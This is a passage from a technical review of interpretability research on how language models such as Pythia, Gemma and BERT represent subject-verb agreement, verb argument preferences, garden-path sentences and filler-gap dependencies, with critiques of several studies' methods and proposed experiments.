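| Model | Making a plural subject singular | Making a singular subject plural |
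|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Removing the plural mark works better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but adding it works better in Llama. So in the larger models, plural nouns still have the features, but it is not always easier to make a subject singular than plural.

The autoencoder could be partly responsible for the pattern. It can activate only a limited number of features, so it uses fewer by marking only the less common of two values, even if the language model represents both in the same way. The neurons in Pythia-1B are better evidence because no autoencoder is involved, and there too the plural detectors respond to singular nouns as they do to words that are not nouns. At the other end of the circuit, however, three neurons are active specifically when the subject is singular. Singular is therefore the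 default in how these models mark nouns, but not at every step on the way to the verb.

A feature that marks plural nouns responds to a property of individual words, and most of that information is already in the embedding table. The feature explains how the model represents a noun's number, but not how it selects which of two nouns the verb agrees with.

### What the errors reveal

Psycholinguists call it "agreement attraction" when a noun other than the subject interferes with the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets are". Language models also become less accurate when such a noun comes between the subject and the verb. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that this may mean the models rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general agreement rule.

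Errors alone are weak evidence for that conclusion, because people make them too, and few linguists would infer from this that English speakers have no concept of a subject. It would help to know whether models are misled in the same circumstances as people. According to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), earlier comparisons tested only distractors in prepositional phrases, and only combinations of singular and plural that produce attraction in people. A model that matches people on those sentences may still be misled by sentences that don't mislead people.

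The results for Pythia-1B rule out the simplest heuristic, which is to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. Yao and colleagues counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. The two sentences have the same distractor but need different verbs, so a model that always followed the nearest noun would score 0%. The fully trained model scored 94.8%. In the cases it got wrong, the distractor differed in number from the subject, so the distractor seems to have some influence.

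A head can produce this pattern without identifying the subject perfectly. Suppose that it gives 60% of its attention to the subject and 30% to the distractor, and that a plural noun contributes 1 and a singular noun 0.

| Sentence | Value that the head passes on |
|---|---|
| "The key to the cabinet" | 0 |
| "The key to the cabinets" | 0.3 |
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.6 |
| "The keys to the cabinets" | 0.9 |

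If the later neurons switch to plural verbs at 0.45, the model gets all four sentences right. If the head's attention shifts a little towards the distractor, the model will get some sentences wrong. A moderate preference for the subject is therefore enough for high accuracy, and a head may "read the subject" only to a degree.

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced one kind of agreement error in Pythia-70M to feature 4:attn:429, which promotes plural verbs. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, such as "likes", because its subject is "minister". But the plural main subject, "lawyers", activates the feature on every later token, including "minister". Removing the feature from the last token eliminated much of this interference. The interference was weaker in "The lawyer that the ministers", where the main subject is singular and adds no plural signal.

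This error comes from the more distant noun, which is the main subject, rather than from a nearby noun mistaken for the subject. The model keeps the main subject's number available throughout the sentence and fails to suppress it when the next verb belongs to another clause.

### What the matching step would have to encode

We can describe the head as reading the subject only if the match between the query at the last token and the keys at earlier tokens depends on syntactic role. The key at "guards" would have to differ between "The guards near the doctor", where "guards" is the subject, and "She saw the guards near the doctor", where it is an object. The query would also have to match the subject of the next verb in particular, since "The guards that the doctor" contains two subjects.

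*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a hand-written program that uses only operations a transformer can perform. It assigns nouns to verbs by matching flat patterns of word classes around the verb, without building a sentence structure. The program made attraction errors at first, but adding a single rule to ignore nouns that follow a preposition prevented them.

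The table compares possible rules for choosing the noun. The last column shows whether the experiments on the Pythia models included sentences like the example.

| Rule | Sentence on which the rule fails | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| the nearest noun | "The guard near the doctors" | yes |
| the second word | "Apparently, the guards near the doctor" | yes |
| the first noun | "At the office, the guards near the doctor" | yes |
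| the first noun not introduced by a preposition | "While the doctor slept, the guards near the door" | no |
| the subject of the main clause | "The guards that the doctor" | yes |
| the subject of the next verb | none | |

The rule "take the first noun not introduced by a preposition" gives the right answer in all the sentences Yao and colleagues used, including those with relative clauses or from Wikipedia. It uses only word order and word class. L13 H7 might follow this rule or a similar one, and the published results would look the same if it did. The rule fails in "The guards that the doctor", but Pythia-70M has a separate circuit for such sentences, which takes the number from the current word, "doctor".

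The methods used to find these circuits were also unlikely to reveal neurons that mark a word as the subject. The sentences in each pair differ only in the subject's number. A neuron that marked "guard" as the subject would therefore have much the same activation in both, and swapping it would do nothing. Replacing its activation with the average would also do little, because the average comes from sentences with a subject in the same position. Relevance patching would not count the neuron's effect on attention. The eighteen neurons could therefore show accurately how the number travels through the model but leave out the units that determine which noun it comes from.

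Solinsky and Pakhomov had originally hypothesized that both the query and the key carry a mark of the subject, and they searched for this mark directly. They chose a head that carries over half of the effect of 0:mlp:134 on the main plural-verb feature, and trained a sparse autoencoder on its queries and keys. They removed each of the autoencoder's 1,024 features from the query, one at a time. The link between subject and verb lost more than half its strength for 11.0% of the features, compared with 11.6% of random directions. The learned features were no better than chance at identifying what the head matches on, and the researchers gave up this part of the analysis.

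## Do any features track what a verb expects of its arguments?

To handle agreement, a model has to find one noun and carry over one property, its number. A verb's expectations about its arguments are more varied. They include selectional preferences, such as a liquid after "She drank the", and subcategorisation, such as a clause after "She hoped".

A model could store both kinds of expectation with the verb, since "drank" typically takes a liquid as its object, whatever the sentence. Syntax matters when the model applies them. "Milk" should become likely as the object of "drank", but not in "She drank near the", where a place makes more sense. A model that had only learned that "drank" and "milk" often occur together would raise the probability of "milk" in both cases.

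### Teaching a model new words

Early studies tried to rule out memorised word pairs by teaching a model words it had never seen. In *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020) taught six invented verbs and six invented nouns to BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The 12 training sentences all had the form "The ___ daxed the blicket", with the subject left blank so that it gave no clue to the meaning. Training changed only the weights for the new words.

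The words belonged to two classes, each with three verbs and three nouns, but each verb appeared with only two of the nouns in its class. With made-up names, one class looked like this:

| | blicket | toma | wug |
|---|---|---|---|
| dax | seen | seen | not seen |
| fep | not seen | seen | seen |
| gorp | seen | not seen | seen |

The verb "dax" never occurred with the noun "wug" in training. But "dax" and another verb, "fep", both occurred with "toma", and "fep" also occurred with "wug". A model that generalises should therefore assign a higher probability to "daxed the wug" than to "dax" with a noun from the other class, a pairing it has also never seen. Over 200 training runs, BERT did so significantly more often than chance. It had formed something like a class of acceptable nouns from two examples of each word.

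However, the invented noun was the object in every training and test sentence, so BERT may have learned only that "dax" goes with "wug", whatever the role of "wug". Testing "The wug daxed the ___" would have helped to show whether BERT had also learned the role.

Thrush and colleagues also found that BERT's expectation of an object hardly depended on the verb. After seeing an invented verb once without an object, BERT readily accepted it with one, but after seeing such a verb once with an object, it usually did not accept it without one. They suggest that BERT treats new verbs as transitive by default. A model can therefore predict an object correctly without having learned anything about the verb.

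Wilson, Petty and Frank tested roles more directly in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023). They used verbs such as "spray" and "load", which allow two word orders, as in "I sprayed the paint onto the door" and "I sprayed the door with the paint". They taught BERT and two related models two new nouns, THAX in place of "paint" and GORX in place of "door". The 12 training sentences in each run used only one verb and one word order.

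The researchers then tested the nouns with eight verbs in 78 sentence structures, including passives and questions. In "The ___ was sprayed with the ___", for example, GORX should be more likely in the first gap and THAX in the second. The three models chose the right noun in 81% to 89% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 4.5 to 9.7 percentage points lower when the two arguments came in the opposite order from the training sentences.

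These results suggest that the models encode which kinds of noun fit each argument of "spray", even when the argument moves. But they could have learned this separately for each construction. The training changed only the embeddings of THAX and GORX. Wilson and colleagues attribute the success to the way these models group words by meaning. Once THAX has an embedding like that of "paint", the model can use THAX wherever it has learned to use "paint", including in passives.

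An invented verb removes that advantage, because the model has never seen it in any construction. When the researchers taught the models a verb with its own preferences, the models applied those preferences correctly in questions that kept the order of the arguments, but did poorly on passives, which reverse it. The models had in effect learned which nouns come before and after the verb, not which are its subjects and objects. All three models are small by current standards, so larger ones might do better.

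### What models learn about verbs from word order

Syntax can also help a model learn a verb's meaning in the first place. Psychologists have proposed that children do this. A child who hears "Let's see if Granny's home" can infer from the clause after "see" that the verb may describe a mental state. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, tested the idea by training small models from scratch on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children. They prepared the text in three versions:

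| Version | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" | nothing |
| Replaced | "you can eat your one when it's built" | which content words occur with the verb |
| Shuffled | "can when cooked eat it's your you supper" | word order |

All the models were tested on ordinary sentences. BERT-style models had to fill in a missing verb, and GPT-2-style models had to assign a higher probability to the original sentence than to a copy with a different verb. On both tasks, models trained on the original text did best and those trained on shuffled text did worst.

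When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with nouns, replacing the surrounding words reduced accuracy more than shuffling them did. If shuffling had hurt verb learning more only because it removes more information than replacement, or makes the ordinary test sentences look unfamiliar, it would probably have hurt noun learning more too. Word order therefore seems especially useful for learning verbs. It mattered more for mental verbs such as "want" and "think" than for physical verbs such as "push" and "eat". In the GPT-2 models, shuffling reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points for mental verbs and by 5 for physical ones.

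The replaced text contains almost no evidence that "eat" usually takes food as its object. Models trained on it still predicted verbs better than models trained on shuffled text, which kept "eat" and "supper" in the same sentence. A model can evidently learn a lot about where verbs occur without learning their selectional preferences, so good verb prediction is weak evidence that it has learned them.

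The benefit of word order may not come from syntactic roles either. The replacement left function words in place, so a model could have learned to predict "want" from the "to" that often follows it. Zhu and colleagues list function words among the cues that future studies should isolate. Keeping noun phrases intact during shuffling helped the models learn nouns but not verbs.

If models learn verbs largely from the constructions they occur in, a verb's embedding may contain information about those constructions. Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020) found signs of this in *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*. They collected about 50,000 human judgments on whether each of 200 verbs sounds better in the pattern "Ava gave him something" or "Ava gave something to him", then trained linear models to predict the judgments from GPT-2 Large's activations. Immediately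 after the verb, the predictions were already good in the earliest layers, so the embedding probably contains the preference. Later in the sentence, only the intermediate layers still gave good predictions.

This result concerns subcategorisation, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the information. It also makes token identity a more plausible explanation for any unit that seems to track a verb's expectations, because the unit could just be responding to information in the verb's embedding.

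### An attention head that favours instruments

*Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find a component that controls a preference of this kind. It uses unfinished sentences such as "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". The next word could be an instrument, such as "saw", making the phrase describe the cutting, or an attribute, such as "notch", making it describe the beam.

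They wrote 100 prompts for Gemma-2-2B. Each began with two short sentences that introduced both options, an instrument and an attribute, such as "A carpenter has a saw" and "A beam has a notch". The model completed 75% of the prompts with the instrument, 4% with the attribute and 21% with something else.

To find the source of this preference, they used logit attribution, which measures how much a component directly adds to the score of each possible next word. If $o_h$ is what head $h$ writes to the residual stream at the last token, and $u_w$ is the unembedding vector for word $w$, the head's contribution to the choice is

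$$D_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{notch}} - u_{\text{saw}})$$

A positive value favours the attribute and a negative value favours the instrument. They calculated it for all 208 heads, eight in each of 26 layers. The heads with a consistent effect were mostly in early layers and favoured the instrument. The strongest was L0H2, in the first layer. Only a few neurons in the first MLP had a noticeable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the heads.

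Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the head's value vectors by negative numbers from −1 to −5. The multiplier is 1 when nobody intervenes.

| Next word | Normal | After scaling L0H2 |
|---|---|---|
| the instrument | 75% | 33% |
| the attribute | 4% | 36% |
| something else | 21% | 31% |

Scaling L0H2 had a much stronger effect on which noun the model names than scaling other heads did. The researchers interpret L0H2 as a head with a strong selectional preference.

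### What a head in the first layer can compute

The architecture makes that interpretation unlikely, because a head in the first layer has only token embeddings to work with. We can write its contribution as a sum over the earlier tokens:

$$D = \sum_s a_s\, (v_s W_O) \cdot (u_{\text{notch}} - u_{\text{saw}})$$

Here $a_s$ is the attention from the final "a" to position $s$. In the first layer, the value $v_s$ depends only on the token at $s$, and the attention score depends only on that token, the final "a" and the distance between them.

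Replacing "cuts" with "admires" gives a verb that doesn't take an instrument, but the scores and values at "saw" and "notch" stay the same as long as the two verbs have the same number of tokens. Softmax may change both attention weights, but only by a common factor, so the balance between the two terms stays the same. If the head favours "saw" because it copies nouns from the context, it will still do so after "admires".

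Only the verb's own term changes with the verb. Through that term, "cuts" could directly raise the score of "saw". But the noun "cuts" in "The cuts in the beam with a" would have much the same effect, so this would be an association between two words rather than an expectation about an argument. "Carpenter" could raise the score of "saw" in the same way.

The order of the sentences in the prompts suggests another explanation. The sentence about the instrument comes first in every full prompt the paper prints, and the appendix lists all the pairs in the same order. Arnold and Gröbner report no version with the order reversed. "Saw" is therefore always further from the end than "notch", and a head that gives more weight to distant tokens would look like a head for instruments. Testing prompts that start with "A beam has a notch" would separate the two explanations.

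The scaling experiment also doesn't show how much L0H2 contributes to the normal preference. The researchers tried only negative multipliers, which reverse the head's output, and not a multiplier of 0, which would remove it. At −5, a contribution in favour of "saw" becomes one against it that is five times as strong. The experiment shows that reversing and amplifying the head's output can change the answer, but the 75% might have been nearly the same without the head.

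Scaling L0H2's output also has side effects. The output passes through 25 more layers, so the change could disturb many later computations. Instruments lost 42 percentage points, but attributes gained only 32, and the other 10 went to words that were neither option.

Finally, the study's words do not always fit the roles it assigns them. In "The chef decorated the cake with a", it counts "frosting" as an attribute of the cake, although frosting is what one decorates a cake with. It also counts "vaccine" as an attribute in the prompt about a nurse who treats an arm. Several attributes, such as "broth" and "foam", are awkward after "a", which may be one reason the model named so few of them. The experiment shows a way to influence which of two nouns Gemma names, but it gives little reason to think L0H2 responds to what "cuts" expects.

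### An object or the start of a clause

There is better evidence for subcategorisation. In "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" is the object of "knew". If the sentence continues with "was too long", "the song" becomes the subject of a new clause. Linguists call sentences like the longer one garden-path sentences because readers often follow one reading and then have to abandon it.

Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B process sentences in which the noun phrase after a verb could be its object or the subject of a clause. They compared the probability of a full stop, which fits the object reading, with that of "was", which fits the clause reading. With "knew" as the verb, both models preferred "was". Replacing "knew" with "wrote", which takes a noun phrase here, made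 the full stop relatively more likely, while replacing it with "said", which takes a clause, made "was" relatively more likely. The models' predictions thus depend on what complement the verb allows.

To find the features behind these predictions, they built circuits of learned features with the method of Marks and colleagues. They also used sentences like "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" can be the object of "signed" or the subject of the main clause. The table lists some of the features they found in Pythia, named by layer and number.

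| Feature | Where it is active | Reading that it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 4/8505 | objects and nouns after prepositions | object |
| 3/835 | subjects of clauses that depend on a verb | clause |
| 4/14907 | points where a subordinate clause could end | object, when active on "bill" |
| 0/8234 | the word "the" | neither |

Another group of features in Pythia is active on verbs that take clauses as objects. Of everything in the circuits, this group comes closest to representing what kinds of arguments a verb takes. However, this description is based on the passages that activate the features most strongly, so they could instead be responding to particular verbs such as "said" and "knew".

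The features affect the model's predictions. In "The guitarist knew the song", Hanna and Mueller turned off the subject features and turned on the object features at "song", and turned off the features for clause-taking verbs at "knew". These changes made a full stop more likely than "was" as Pythia's next token, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result also held on nearly 8,000 other sentences of this type.

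In Gemma, the same kind of intervention made "was" almost impossible, but the full stop reached a probability of only 0.004, so other continuations must have gained most of the probability. The intervention seems to have suppressed the clause reading without making the model treat the sentence as complete. Because the researchers changed all the groups together, the result doesn't show how much the verb features contribute. Changing only those features would test whether the model uses them to distinguish an object from a clause.

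The words up to "song" don't determine which reading is correct, and Hanna and Mueller found that Pythia represents both. On the ambiguous sentences, the features for each reading had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half the features in each group were active. These are averages over sentences, but they are high enough that features from both groups must be active together in at least some sentences. A probe for the relation between the verb and the noun also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer but the last.

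The features labelled "object" and "subject" therefore indicate only that a noun is likely to have that role. Feature 4/8505 might not indicate even that, because it is also active on nouns after prepositions and could be responding to any noun that follows a verb or preposition. If it tracks the object role, it should be more active on "song" after "wrote" than after "said" when the surrounding words are otherwise the same.

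### Shallow features in the same circuits

The great majority of the features in these circuits respond to particular words, and most of those features are in the embeddings or the first two layers. Feature 0/8234 is active on "the" and influences the prediction, even though "the" is equally compatible with both readings. Other features had no clear interpretation. The researchers conclude that the models combine syntactic features with heuristics that have little to do with syntax.

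The circuits are also incomplete. Pythia's circuit for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song" has 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20, so it reproduces a fifth of the model's preference. The circuit for sentences like "After the politician signed the bill" has 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. Its preference is over three times as strong as the full model's, probably because it lacks many features that weaken that preference. Reaching a faithfulness close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

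Gemma seems to use different features to answer questions about a sentence than to predict its next word. The researchers gave it "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. The correct answer is no, because somebody else fed the boy the chicken. Gemma answered 83% of such questions correctly for one type of garden-path sentence and 71% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the circuits for answering had almost no features in common with the circuits for predicting the next word, and changing the features used for prediction had little effect on the answers. Many of the important features for answering simply promoted "Yes" or "No".

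### Neurons for classes of verbs

Some neurons respond to groups of verbs with related meanings. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small model trained on children's stories and designed to have neurons that are easy to interpret. Each of its five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only eight can be active at any token, which encourages each neuron to specialise.

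A language model described 100 random neurons, then used its descriptions to judge where each was active. Its accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that was equally good at predicting text. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand. One in the first layer is active on verbs for planning and discussing, such as "plan", "discuss" and "brainstorm", so it seems to respond to a class of verbs. Another, in the fourth layer, is active on throwing, with top examples such as "threw stones" and "threw a newspaper". Its published examples mostly contain "threw", so it may respond to only that verb.

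A selectional preference connects a verb to its arguments, so finding a neuron for a class of verbs is not enough to show one. The planning neuron could help the model predict what people plan, such as a party, but it could also help predict who is speaking or what happens next in the story, or just record what the verb means. Similarly, Grindrod's feature for verbs like "flexed" and "flared" could record a type of movement without making the model more likely to predict body parts.

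One neuron in the last layer comes closer to tracking what a verb expects. It is active on "sure" in phrases like "made sure", and it promotes "to" more strongly than any other word. The cosine similarity between its output vector and the unembedding vector for "to" is 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the second-ranked word, "for". However, this link between an expression and the kind of complement that follows it is only subcategorisation, and the published examples all involve the same fixed phrase.

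Korznikov and colleagues also traced a prediction that depends on meaning. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduces 95% of that probability. It includes neurons for words such as "something" and "to", and one for a character's hunger. Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

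In this circuit, the model predicts a verb from the situation, whereas a selectional preference means predicting a kind of noun from the verb. To show that a neuron for eating tracks such a preference, we would have to find that it makes food words likely after "ate the" but not after "ate near the". The model is very small, and its stories describe simple events, so larger models might organise verbs differently.

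### An experiment that would isolate a preference

None of these studies separates the expectation of an object from the identity or meaning of the verb. One way to do so is to use verbs for which meaning and preference come apart:

| Verbs | Similar meaning? | Prefer the same objects? |
|---|---|---|
| "drank" and "sipped" | yes | yes, liquids |
| "drank" and "ate" | yes | no |
| "drank" and "spilled" | no | yes, mostly liquids |
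| "drank" and "folded" | no | no |

A researcher could start with "The guest drank the" and "The guest folded the", and look for a unit whose activation at the final "the" differs between them. If the unit tracks whether the verb typically takes a liquid as its object, its activation should be similar after "drank", "sipped" and "spilled", and different after "ate". A unit that responds to the meaning of the verb would have similar activations after "drank" and "ate". All these verbs can take a noun phrase, so subcategorisation would not explain the difference.

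Next, the researcher would vary the objects. Let $L$ be a list of liquids and $C$ a list of things made of cloth, and let $p(L \mid s)$ be the total probability that the next word after $s$ is in $L$. The preference is

$$G(s) = \log \frac{p(L \mid s)}{p(C \mid s)}$$

Both lists should include nouns that rarely occur with the verbs, such as "brine" or "tarpaulin". If activating the unit makes "milk" more likely but not "brine", the unit may have stored common phrases rather than a preference for liquids. An increase for "beans" could likewise come from the idiom "spilled the beans".

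Other sentences would test whether the preference depends on the object role. If it does, the unit should be inactive after "The guest drank near the", because the next noun is not the object of "drank", and after "The guest who drank folded the", because the next noun is the object of "folded". A unit that responds whenever "drank" appears earlier in the sentence would fail both tests.

The last step is to patch only the verb's expectation. The researcher would run "The guest spilled the" as the source and "The guest folded the" as the base, then copy the unit's activation at the final "the" from the source to the base, leaving the residual stream at "folded" unchanged. As with sufficiency for the agreement circuit, the score is the share of the difference between base and source that the patch accounts for.

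If $G$ is −4 for the base, 4 for the source and 2 after the patch, the unit accounts for $6/8$, or 75%, of the difference between the two preferences. A unit found with "drank" should also pass this test with "spilled", which has a different meaning.

A large effect would still be ambiguous if the patch also carried the verb's identity. To check, the researcher could keep the patch and supply an object that suits the original verb, giving "The guest folded the towel". "In half" should then remain a likely continuation. If "on the floor" became more likely instead, the patch would have changed which event the model represents, not only which object it expects.

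## Do different constructions and languages share the same grammatical units?

Most of the units described so far come from a single type of sentence, such as "The guard near the doctors". If a unit has the same function in constructions that share few words, a list of words explains its behavior poorly.

The strength of this evidence depends on what else the constructions share. Questions and relative clauses can both contain "who", and very different types of sentence can have the same likely next token. A unit that responds to "who", or that only makes a full stop more likely, would also have an effect in several constructions.

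### Fillers and gaps

In "The lion ate the gazelle", the object follows the verb. English also has constructions in which it comes earlier:

- a question: "What did the lion eat?"
- a relative clause: "the gazelle that the lion ate"
- a cleft: "It was the gazelle that the lion ate"

Linguists call the early phrase the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Many theories treat the link between them, the filler–gap dependency, as the same relation in all three constructions.

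A language model needs this relation to predict the next token. After "I know who the man liked", a full stop is likely because "who" already serves as the object. After "I know that the man liked", the sentence still needs an object, such as "him". The model must therefore still have some information about the filler, "who", when it reaches the verb.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models carry this information in the same way in seven constructions. Each has a matching sentence without a gap:

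| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | "I know who the man liked" + "." | "I know that the man liked" + "him" |
| Question after "wonder" | "I wonder who the man liked" + "." | "I wonder if the man liked" + "him" |
| Main question | "Who did the man like" + "?" | "Did the man like" + "him" |
| Relative clause | "The boy who the man liked" + "was" | "The boy and the man liked" + "him" |
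| Cleft | "It was the boy that the man liked" + "." | "It was clear that the man liked" + "the boy" |
| Pseudo-cleft | "Who the man liked" + "was" | "That the man liked" + "it" |
| Topicalisation | "Actually, the boy the man liked" + "." | "Actually, the man liked" + "the boy" |

They used DAS to find one direction for each layer and position from the filler to the verb, training some directions on sentences of a single construction and others on all the constructions but one. They then patched along each direction in constructions it was not trained on and measured the effect with CausalGym's log odds-ratio, taking the best layer at each position. The results were similar for models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

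### How much transferred

The directions had a clear effect in new constructions. The table gives average scores derived from the study's regression for the smallest model. "Same animacy" means that training and test sentences were both about people ("who") or both about things ("what").

| Test sentences | Filler | "the" | "man" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions from training, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
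| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Constructions from training, other animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

A score of 2.0 means the patch changed the odds between the two continuations by a factor of about 7. At "man", a direction kept about two-thirds of its strength in a construction it wasn't trained on. "Man" is the same word in both sentences of a pair, so the direction there must carry information from an earlier position.

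The effect also depends on the words. At the filler, moving from "who" to "what" within familiar constructions weakened the effect more than moving to a new construction did. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where one sentence makes another with a similar structure easier to process, especially if they share words. The sentences about things also had "it" instead of "him" as the next token and used verbs such as "built" instead of "liked", so the filler may not be the only cause. Still, a purely syntactic unit should not depend on whether a question uses "who" or "what", because the syntax is the same.

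### Could the direction track "who" or the next token?

In five of the seven constructions, the filler is "who" or "what". A direction that responded only to these words would transfer among the five, whatever their structure. Transfer was stronger between constructions with the same type of filler, which is some sign of this. In the study's regression, the difference was about 1.5 at the filler and 2.1 at the following "the".

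Clefts and topicalisation are better tests because their fillers are ordinary noun phrases. When the researchers left out one construction at a time, clefts benefited more from the others than relative clauses and questions after "know" and "wonder" did. We would expect the opposite if the direction represented the word "who". Topicalisation, however, received surprisingly little transfer for such a rare construction. English also has relative clauses without "who", as in "the boy the man liked". If a direction trained on questions worked equally well on these clauses, it could not depend on the word.

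The next token is a less likely explanation. The gap sentences end in three different tokens (".", "?" and "was"), so a direction that only promoted the full stop would fail in several constructions. A direction could still work by making "him" less likely. Boguraev and colleagues therefore included a control task with the same next tokens but no filler, in which "Last night some man ran" should be followed by a full stop and "Yesterday that boy liked" by "him". The filler–gap directions had much less effect on this task, even at the verb.

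The control is informative only at the verb, though. "Last night" and "Yesterday" don't indicate whether an object will follow, so patching at those words should do little whichever explanation is correct. The other control, which is about agreement, has a similar weakness. It compares "The boy that the man liked" with "The boys that the man liked", which both contain a gap, so a direction for gaps should have the same value in both.

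### Frequency and clause boundaries

Boguraev and colleagues found that directions from rare constructions tended to transfer less, and that rare constructions tended to benefit more from the directions of others. In 16,622 English sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only 20 clefts, six pseudo-clefts and six cases of topicalisation. They suggest that the model learns robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuses them for rare ones that resemble them. The pattern is only suggestive, because the study compared so few constructions and relative clauses don't fit it well: they are the most common construction but transferred little.

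Longer sentences are a harder test because the model has to keep the filler available through another clause. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler "who" belongs to the second verb, "liked". Directions trained on short sentences worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", where the model cannot yet tell that the sentence will be long. Their effect dropped at "said", stayed low over the next words and recovered towards "liked". A single unit that marks a filler as not yet matched to its gap should have worked throughout. The drop may be partly due to "said", since the short sentences contained no verbs like it.

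### When the dependency is blocked

A filler cannot link to a gap in every position. "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Linguists call a phrase that blocks the link an island. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared 25 models with human ratings of such sentences, which range by degrees from acceptable to unacceptable. How strongly each model predicted a gap correlated with the ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80.

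They then trained DAS directions on ordinary questions and tested them on 33 templates with coordinated verb phrases, using GPT-2, Pythia-410M and a small Qwen model. They also trained directions on flipped labels and subtracted their effect. The more a model accepted a gap in a template, the stronger the transfer.

Part of this correlation follows from how the quantities are defined. With $S$ for surprisal, the negative log probability of a token, the expectation of a gap is

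$$L = \big[S(\text{the} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{the} \mid \text{that})\big] - \big[S(\text{.} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{.} \mid \text{that})\big]$$

Here "what" and "that" stand for the two versions of the sentence. Replacing the entire "that" sentence with the "what" sentence would produce a log odds-ratio of

$$\log \frac{p(\text{the} \mid \text{that})}{p(\text{.} \mid \text{that})} + \log \frac{p(\text{.} \mid \text{what})}{p(\text{the} \mid \text{what})} = L$$

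If a direction always carries the same share of the difference between the two sentences, its effect will correlate perfectly with $L$. The finding still suggests that the models use no separate mechanism for the acceptable cases. "What" and the full stop are the same in all the templates, so neither can explain why the effect varies.

The variation might be explained by a simpler rule, in which a model expects a gap only if no earlier verb has its own object. The model could follow this rule without representing coordination. In many of the acceptable sentences, the first verb has no object, as in "looked down", while the verb in "hates art" has one. The researchers also trained directions on the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable cases and projected ordinary text onto them. From the results, they suggest that the models represent "and" differently when it links related events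 than when it merely lists things.

### Models trained on less text

Pythia learned from a very large collection of text, so it may have seen enough examples to handle each construction separately. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the experiment on a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture. Its training text had about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They compared main questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from it. After 100 million tokens of training, the log odds-ratios were:

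| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalisation | 7.8 | 9.8 |

A direction from the other construction was 63% to 74% as effective as one from the same construction. After 10 million tokens, the effects were still weak, at around 3 even within a single construction. Transfer was stronger from topicalisation to questions than from questions to topicalisation, contrary to the idea that common constructions supply the mechanism for rare ones.

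Punctuation could explain some of this transfer, as Desai and Nair acknowledge. In both constructions, a punctuation mark should follow the verb when there is a gap, and a noun or pronoun when there isn't, so a direction that favoured punctuation would work in both. Their four conditions did not include a control task like the one with "ran" and "liked", so their evidence for a shared dependency is weaker than the evidence from Pythia.

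Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) report a more negative result in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, which studied an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They added 864 clefts and matching sentences without gaps to its training text of about 3 million sentences, then retrained it. If the network had a common mechanism, training on clefts should have improved its handling of other constructions. After retraining, it still had not learned topicalisation, and its performance on the constructions it already handled had not changed significantly.

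Adding examples of topicalisation itself only partly worked. The network learned to predict a gap after a filler, but it still assigned lower surprisal to the ungrammatical "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese" than to "In fact, Mary bought the cheese". Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately from surface patterns.

The two kinds of result are compatible. A model could learn each construction separately, from examples of that construction, and still end up with similar directions for all of them, since they all require the same prediction after the verb. The LSTM may also have needed more than 864 examples, or a transformer might generalise better. Transfer between directions shows what a trained model uses, but it doesn't show that learning one construction helped the model learn another.

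### Do different kinds of agreement use the same units?

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a simpler method to compare many more grammatical phenomena. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using 67 English phenomena from BLiMP, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost".

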